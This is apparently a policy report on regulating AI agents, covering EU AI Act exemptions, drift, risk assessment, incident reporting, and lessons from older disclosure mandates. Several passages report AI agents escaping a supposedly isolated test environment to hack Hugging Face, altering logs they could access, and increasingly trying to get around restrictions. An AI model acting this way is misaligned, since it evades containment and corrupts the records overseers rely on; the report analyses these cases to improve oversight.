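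- GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to customers, so an exemption for work before release fits it badly. However, Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity.
- A company may owe duties for a model that it never sells. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that internal models are outside the Act. One of the Act's recitals, which help courts to interpret it, frees a company from the model rules when it uses its own model for purely internal processes. But those processes must not be essential to a product or service for others, or affect people's rights. A prototype that helped to build the next commercial model might fail that test.

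Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. An incident involving only an unreleased prototype would be the hardest case, and it is also the kind outsiders know least about.

The European Commission is treating the Act as applicable. In October its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, as first reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The regulator evidently did not find the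 answers it needed in the public reports, although OpenAI's ran to 37 pages.

*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month, though the decision might slip to January. On 6 December, the Commission was still "assessing" the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies may also object to the timing, because the model rules have applied since August 2025 but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, after the intrusion at Hugging Face.

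If the Commission loses the dispute over the exemption, EU law will have much the same gap as the American bills whose requirements begin at release. Legislators could close the gap by stating that the exemption ends when a test affects someone outside the company.

### When drift becomes a substantial modification

An agent already in use can also change without a new release, through the runtime drift described earlier. The AI Act handles changes to high-risk systems through a test of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23). A change after sale counts as substantial if both of these are true:

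- The developer did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements.
- It affects whether the system meets those requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the developer assessed the system.

A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the developer determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

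Suppose the recruitment agent keeps notes on which candidates recruiters choose, as the developer planned and documented. After six months, the agent has begun to favour graduates of two universities, which the developer did not plan. It is therefore unclear whether the change is a substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues identify the boundary between anticipated adaptation and substantial modification as one of the main compliance problems for agents.

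A developer could exploit the uncertainty by documenting that the agent "will adapt to recruiters' preferences" and treating every later change as planned, so the regulator should require measurable limits. For example, the developer could promise that the agent will wrongly reject no more than 2% of qualified applicants from any group in a standard test. A higher rate would then count as unplanned, whatever caused it.

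Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the Act. This conclusion is sound if "untraceable" means that nobody has recorded what changed. The Act requires logs and consistent performance throughout a system's life, and a company without records cannot show that its current agent still resembles the one it assessed.

If "untraceable" means that nobody can explain why the behaviour changed, the conclusion would rule out far too many agents. Anthropic had Claudius's messages and notes and still could not explain why it said it would wear a blue blazer. Few agents would meet a standard that required such explanations, and the Act does not clearly require them.

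The narrower reading works better as a design rule, because the regular snapshots of an agent's tools and memory suggested earlier would supply the missing record. To detect drift, the developer could give the recruitment agent the same 500 old applications twice, once with its memory empty and once with its current memory. The developer would repeat each run a few times, because the agent's answers vary even when its memory is the same. If 40 candidates were consistently shortlisted in one condition but not the other, the developer would know that the memory was affecting the agent's choices, even if it could not identify the note responsible.

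An agent that finds new tools while running, or whose supplier replaces the model without notice, would be much harder to trace. The conclusion therefore applies only to some designs of high-risk agents. It could also become less severe before the duties start in December 2027, because Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, when most of the technical standards were still confidential drafts. The standards bodies aimed to finish them by the end of that year.

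### Assessing the limits on an agent

One reply to the whole objection is that an assessor doesn't need to predict an agent's actions if something else limits the damage. The maximum-loss calculation for the refund agent works this way. Anthropic and the Journal could have used a similar calculation for the newsroom shop to work out that they could lose the stock and whatever the agent could spend, without having to imagine a forged board resolution.

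The Hugging Face incident shows how an assessment made before release can fail. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment, so an honest assessor would probably have reported that the agents could not reach the internet. Assessors should also suppose that each limit fails, then ask who would notice and how soon. In July, asking this could have revealed that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover these tests. OpenAI's managers would have learned this first, a regulator only if the law gave it access to the assessment, and Hugging Face probably not at all.

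Limits are more dependable when the agent cannot change them. For example, a payment company's cap on refunds is safer than a cap in software that the agent can edit. But even a good cap needs new tests as models improve, and OpenAI expects other models, including free ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

A list of the people an agent with open web access might affect would be almost endless. The assessor could still have asked whether a research task needed the whole web, and what the agent should do when a site's rules forbid automated use. Asking these questions might have prevented some of the activity on government sites, though the agencies would not have seen the answers.

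### Reassessing after defined changes

A law could require a new assessment after specified changes. In the newsroom trial, the obvious times for one were when the agent began serving outsiders instead of colleagues and when it was allowed to spend money without approval. A reviewer who repeated the old tests with journalists as customers would probably have found the weakness in a day.

At OpenAI, the best occasion for an assessment was the restart of testing after the security incident of 5 July. If someone had had to find out why the incident happened and ask other teams for related observations before testing restarted, the reports from late May might have reached the people in charge. This would have been little work compared with dealing with what followed. OpenAI has since clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Staff should pause the activity if they cannot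 establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

Reassessment needs a regular schedule as well as a list of triggers, because some changes have no obvious starting point. OpenAI later found that attempts to get around restrictions had become more frequent during a training run, and no single event would have prompted a review. Claudius's odd behaviour on 31 March did not follow any announced change either. Only the company learns the results of a reassessment unless the law requires it to share them.

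### Keeping records and reporting incidents

Logs and incident reports are meant to help people learn from the first failure that an assessment did not predict. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what an incident report should contain and which records developers and deployers should keep for investigators. It emphasizes the tools an agent used and its written reasoning. In one example, an agent with access to a user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable. An investigator would want to know what the user had asked for, which commands the agent ran and why it continued.

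Hugging Face's records showed what the agents had done, but it took OpenAI's records to show whose they were. Victims and developers therefore both need to keep logs, and an investigator needs access to both sets. The agents also must not have access to the logs. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents altered some records they could access, though METR and Redwood did not see them successfully change the main record.

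A reporting duty would probably have changed little at Hugging Face. The EU's code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cyberattack after learning that their model was involved, and OpenAI disclosed the incident within a day or two. The signs in late May would probably not have counted as a serious incident, so no report would have been due when it could have helped most.

A reporting duty would have made more difference in the smaller cases. OpenAI would have had to report the wiki posts instead of leaving outside researchers to find them, and the agencies might have heard sooner about activity on their sites. But the duty would cover such cases only if its threshold were lower than SB 53's, and a low threshold could overwhelm a regulator with reports of agents reading public pages. Developers could promptly tell an affected organisation about any attempt to break in,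 and send the regulator a periodic count of lesser cases. OpenAI has introduced its own framework for tracking and disclosing such behaviour, but the company decides what to include and can change the rules.

For the worst incidents, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation, with access to the models and training data. The Hugging Face review partly met this standard. METR and Redwood took no payment and received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their reasoning. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so outsiders still have only the company's account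 of why it missed the early signs. A law that required independent investigations would have to let the investigator or a regulator set the scope.

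## Whether mandatory disclosure and assessment have changed conduct in other fields

Supporters of mandates expect a company that must study its agent's effects and publish the results to find problems it would otherwise have missed, while critics expect it to complete the paperwork without changing its conduct. No mandate written for AI agents has been in force long enough to settle this, so the best evidence comes from older duties covering hiring software, government algorithms, construction projects, personal data and listed companies. Most studies of these duties count documents, because that is much easier than finding out what an organisation would have done without the duty.

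### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the closest precedent for a duty on the retailer's recruitment agent. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences in outcomes between sexes, races and ethnic groups. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

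The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 fails the US hiring guideline mentioned earlier, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, unless someone challenged it under another law.

In a study by Wright and colleagues, *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, they checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

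The 95% of these employers without a report did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a recruiter's. If two retailers bought the same recruitment agent, only one might need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer without a report may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true.

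Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer that used such tools elsewhere had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. This is the study's clearest sign that the law changed conduct, though applicants benefited only if human recruiters were fairer than the software.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study described clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and the employer's lawyers might consider a lawsuit a bigger risk than a fine of up to $1,500 a day.

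Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because each audit contains many ratios, and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count towards the 53%.

Even the good ratios may be unreliable, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose an agent shortlists 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, giving the women a ratio of 0.9. If it also rejected 50 applicants who did not state their sex, and all of them were women, the women's selection rate would fall to 30% and their ratio to 0.6. When Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case assumption for each group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data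 resembled the others.

Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool in use. The law lets employers pool their data, so a retailer could publish an audit with little or no data on its own applicants. Auditors can use test data where real data are scarce, and some generated applicants' scores with a random number function. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

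The city did little to correct any of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 published audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

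Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study. That may change, because the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* reported in November 2026 that the department had gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making was among its targets. So far, though, Local Law 144 is mostly evidence of what happens when employers decide, unchecked, whether the law covers them.

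An autonomy trigger could fail in the same way. If a retailer judged its refund agent to be at Level 3 and published nothing, an outsider could not tell whether the retailer was right. A law could require every company that uses an agent for hiring or payments to file a short statement saying whether the duty applies and why. The statement would cost little, and a regulator could penalise a false one. The permissions test suggested earlier would also leave the company less to interpret.

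### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate administrative decisions. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* gives two questions from an early version, about who collected the training data and whether the system makes it possible to override human decisions.

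According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a share of the maximum, determines the system's impact level. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, it can deduct 15% from its risk score.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Peer review | Who makes the final decision | Highest approval needed |
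|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | None | The system may | None specified |
| II | 26% to 50% | Required | The system may | None specified |
| III | 51% to 75% | Required | A person | Head of the department |
| IV | 76% to 100% | Required, with more reviewers | A person | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Departments therefore have a reason to keep the score low. A system with 95 risk points would score 56% and be at Level III. With enough safeguards, its score would fall to 48%, and it could make final decisions without a person. That might be fair if the safeguards work, but the department fills in the questionnaire itself.

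The Government of Canada tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so a department that knows less about its system can face fewer requirements. Suppose a benefits system would score 90 points, or 53%, with every question answered. If the department did not know the answers to questions worth six of those points, the score would fall to just under 50% and the system would drop from Level III to Level II. Many answers might be unknown for an agent built on another company's model, so an assessment of agents should give unknown answers the highest score.

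One of the system's strengths is that departments must post their final assessments on a government website, where World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 by August 2024. Canada's federal register of AI has since listed 409 systems. But 86% are for internal use and many may not make or support administrative decisions, so the difference between the two counts doesn't show how many assessments are missing.

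One of the published documents, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage employment insurance work, reports 30 risk points, or 18% of the maximum. This puts the system at Level I, so the department did not have to get a peer review or notify the people affected. Systems at the three higher levels must be peer reviewed, according to the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

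The World Privacy Forum warns that scores like these can create risks of their own if officials make mistakes or misread them. Nobody appears to have measured whether the assessments led departments to change or abandon systems. Departments complete the questionnaire at the design stage and again before the system goes into use, but they have to publish only the second version. If they published both, researchers could at least see which answers had changed.

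### Assessments inside the US government

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI before using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. Each assessment must cover the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its potential effects, its costs and a plan for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not develop the system must review it, and an official must formally accept the remaining risk.

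Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the memorandum's minimum requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. This is a stronger consequence than Local Law 144 has, but the officer who can grant the waiver works for the agency that wants the system. The phrase "principal basis" also gives agencies some of the discretion that New York gave employers, because an agency could argue that its agent only informs an official's decision.

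Agencies have mainly reported inventories of their AI uses. In December 2024, under an earlier memorandum that imposed similar duties, 37 agencies listed more than 1,700 uses and classified 227 of them as affecting rights or safety. They sought extra time to meet the requirements for most of the 227. Agencies responded better than they had to the 2020 order on AI inventories. But an inventory can show only that an agency has completed an assessment, and agencies do not have to publish the assessments. It is too early to tell whether M-25-21 has stopped or improved any system.

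### Fifty years of environmental statements

The National Environmental Policy Act, which has required environmental statements for major federal projects since 1970, has by far the longest record. Researchers can find the statements easily because the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a public database of them. The Scottish Government's research review *Impact assessment in governments* lists this database as one of a few exceptions to the usual lack of such records.

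Environmental assessment seems to have a real but modest effect on projects. In a 2004 review of research from several countries, Matthew Cashmore and colleagues concluded that it had only a limited influence on how developers designed projects and whether authorities approved them. Timing is one likely reason. The Scottish Government found several studies in which officials carried out impact assessments after the main decisions, and some health assessments were not finished in time to reach the decision-makers. A retailer that assessed its refund agent a week before launch would have the same problem, since it would already have paid for the agent and trained its staff.

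Counting changes in the published statements may miss the Act's largest effect. An agency can avoid writing a full statement if it alters a project enough to make the environmental effects insignificant. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen argued in 2002 that this gives agencies a strong reason to improve projects early. An autonomy trigger could work the same way if retailers added real approval steps to stay below it. It could also lead them to have an employee approve every action without reviewing it, so a regulator would have to check whether the approval steps were real.

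The forecasts in environmental impact statements were often poor. In the 1980s, Paul Culhane and colleagues checked 239 forecasts from 29 statements against outcomes. Fewer than a third were clearly accurate, and although few were plainly wrong, many were too vague to test. Forecasts about agents should be much easier to check if the law requires numbers. A retailer that predicts its agent will issue wrongful refunds in 0.2% of cases can compare that figure with tens of thousands of results within a month.

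The time and paperwork involved are better documented. Environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years, according to the White House Council on Environmental Quality, and final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages. Agencies often spent part of that time waiting for funding, permits or changes to the project. In 2023 Congress set limits of two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages for unusually complex projects. The page limits exclude appendices, so agencies can move material there.

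Even a two-year procedure would be useless for most agents, since the model would probably be obsolete by the end. The full environmental process is also rare. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2014 that fewer than 1% of reviews under the Act involved a full statement, and that about 95% of federal actions fell into categories exempt from detailed study. A law on agents could likewise require a one-page check for most agents and a full assessment for those that could do serious damage.

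Much of the Act's force came from the courts. People affected by a project could sue over an inadequate statement, and a judge could stop the project until the agency corrected the statement. This gave agencies a reason to take objections seriously, but also to write hundreds of pages in case someone sued.

The Supreme Court narrowed this review in May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil from Utah. A lower court had rejected the project's 3,600-page impact statement because it did not fully examine the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court disagreed and told judges to defer to agencies' reasonable choices about how much to study. It also held that agencies do not have to assess the effects of separate projects that come before or after the one under review.

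Legislators writing AI laws would face the same question about where an assessment should stop, although the ruling does not apply to those laws. A model developer could argue that a retailer's use of its model is a separate project. If the law allowed this, the developer could leave effects on the retailer's customers out of its assessment, and someone else would have to assess them. Researchers can also track whether environmental statements get shorter or worse now that agencies are less likely to lose in court, but the ruling's influence will be hard to separate from that of the 2023 limits, which took effect shortly before it.

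### Data protection assessments

Data protection impact assessments are the closest equivalent to the assessment a retailer would write about an AI agent, but organisations rarely have to publish them. Researchers therefore cannot take a representative sample, and most of what outsiders know comes from disputes and from governments that chose to publish theirs.

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, launched its chatbot My AI in Britain in early 2023 after writing a data protection assessment. That October the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks, particularly to children, and warned that it might order Snap to stop offering the chatbot. Snap rewrote the assessment, and the regulator accepted the new version in May 2024. Millions of people had used the chatbot by then. The threat clearly improved the assessment,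 but it is less clear how much safer the chatbot became.

In 2018 the Dutch government published an assessment of Microsoft Office that identified eight high risks, including Microsoft's collection of data about how officials used the software. Microsoft changed the software and its contract, and a second assessment in 2019 found that the government could remove those risks by using the right settings. The government had bargaining power because it had about 300,000 workstations and could have bought other software. A shop with 20 employees would have much less, so the supplier of its refund agent might ignore an equally good assessment.

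Who writes the assessment matters too. In 2008 Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared two US agencies that had the same legal duty to assess privacy. The State Department wrote a very thin assessment of its plan to put radio chips in passports, while the Department of Homeland Security examined its new border system much more thoroughly. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed the difference largely to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had expert staff, some independence and a role in decisions. A comparison of two agencies can't prove this, but it suggests that a retailer whose sales team assessed the refund agent would learn less than one that gave the job to someone with the authority to delay the launch.

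These cases are encouraging but unusual, because the organisations were large and a regulator, a major customer or a powerful internal office took an interest. Thousands of other companies may have filed away assessments that nobody read, or skipped them altogether. The evidence can show that a data protection assessment sometimes changes a product, but not how often.

### Reporting cyber incidents to investors

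US securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about important events and risks. Since 2023, they have had to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. They must also describe every year how they manage cyber risks.

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose the same two duties for AI in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a policy brief for the Social Science Research Council. They argue that the cyber rule "seems to have worked" in combination with strong enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Reports became faster and easier to compare, they write, and companies appear to be devoting more resources to the problem. They also credit SEC guidance from 2011, which gave companies years to prepare. But the brief doesn't measure any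 of these changes, or whether companies suffered fewer or smaller breaches.

The SEC did take enforcement action. In October 2024, for example, four technology companies agreed to pay it a total of about $7 million over misleading statements about a hack. Those statements predated the 2023 rule and its four-day deadline, so the case is better evidence for punishing misleading statements than for the deadline.

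The brief has better evidence on what companies report about AI when no rule requires them to report incidents. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related reports of the kind that companies file when something important happens, covering November 2022 to September 2025. Nearly all concerned business matters such as contracts and financial results, and risks rarely appeared. Of the reports that a small AI model could read, it classified about two thirds as positive in tone. Companies evidently use voluntary reports to announce good news, much as New York employers seem to have published their better audits.

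Securities disclosure would miss most harm to customers, because it exists to protect investors. In the earlier example, the refund agent wrongly kept €3,200 a day from shoppers, or about €1.2 million a year. A retailer with annual sales of €10 billion could reasonably decide this was too small to report, and the money might count as a small gain for shareholders. The rules also exclude unlisted companies, which included OpenAI and Anthropic when the brief appeared. Strauss and colleagues want Congress to make it harder for such large companies to stay private.

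### What separates stronger mandates from weaker ones

*Assembling Accountability* (2023), from the New York research institute Data & Society, offers one way to compare these cases. It divides impact assessment into ten components, including the event that triggers it, public access, the choice of assessor, and redress for harm, and describes how each can fail. Four features seem to matter most here: how clear the trigger is, whether the results are public, whether anyone can refuse permission, and what happens to those who don't comply.

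| Mandate | Who first decides whether it applies | What the public sees | Who can stop the activity | Evidence of changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employer | Summary on the employer's website | Nobody, on the basis of a poor result | One employer kept its tools out of New York hiring |
| Canada's assessment | Department | Final assessment | Department head at Level III; Treasury Board at Level IV | Not measured |
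| M-25-21 | Agency | Inventory entry | Agency's own officials | Too early |
| Environmental statements | Agency; courts can disagree | Full statement | Agency; courts until it corrects the statement | Modest changes; some projects redesigned early |
| Data protection assessments | Organisation; regulators can disagree | Usually nothing | Regulator | Clear in a few prominent cases |
| Cyber incident reports | Company; the SEC can disagree | Full report | Nobody | Faster reports, according to Strauss and colleagues |

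The clearest changes came where someone outside the organisation could block its plans. Snap rewrote its assessment when the regulator threatened its chatbot, and Microsoft changed its software when it risked losing a large customer. Federal agencies took environmental objections seriously partly because a judge could halt construction. A retailer would have a similar reason to take its assessment seriously if a regulator could suspend the refund agent until the retailer fixed the faults.

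Requiring permission can delay projects, and the reviewer may refuse something useful. A regulator that had to approve each agent in advance would soon have a long queue. The British approach to Snap was less burdensome because the company could launch based on its own assessment, and the regulator stepped in only when it had doubts. The drawback is that people are already using the product by the time the regulator steps in.

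Publication helped least where an organisation could choose whether to publish. New York's employers had good reason to hide a poor result, because the penalty for not publishing was small and an honest report could help someone sue. For a fine to deter this, its amount multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed the expected cost of publishing. Suppose an employer thinks that publishing a bad audit would cost $2 million in lawsuits. If it has a 5% chance of being caught for not publishing, the fine would have to exceed $40 million. With a 50% chance, a fine of just over $4 million would be enough. Better inspection would therefore be more realistic than enormous fines, and a central register would make missing reports easier to spot.

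Full publication can also work without a fine. Anyone who reads a Canadian assessment can criticise the department's answers, and environmental groups used published statements to bring their lawsuits. But this depends on someone reading the documents, and a public file of 100,000 refund-agent assessments would be of little use to shoppers unless researchers, journalists or competitors could search it and compare error rates.

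A clear trigger is probably necessary for the rest to work, since a regulator can't punish a missing assessment without showing that the law required it, but it is not enough. The SEC's cyber rule depends on the rather vague idea of materiality, yet companies file reports because the SEC can challenge their judgement and courts have spent decades explaining the term. An autonomy trigger would have no such history at first, so it would need to be more precise.

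These findings come from six mandates that differ in many ways. Local Law 144 had a vague trigger, scattered publication, no power of refusal and almost no enforcement, so nobody can tell which weakness did the most harm. The strongest examples are also the most visible, and if a company dropped a bad idea because of an assessment, there would be no public record of it. There is almost no direct evidence on whether the people these laws are meant to protect ended up better off.

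Legislators could make the next mandate easier to judge by requiring a randomly chosen half of the companies in an industry to write assessments a year before the rest. Both groups would report the same error rates from the beginning. If wrongful refusals in retail, for example, fell faster among the companies that had to write assessments, that would be better evidence than any of these older laws has produced.
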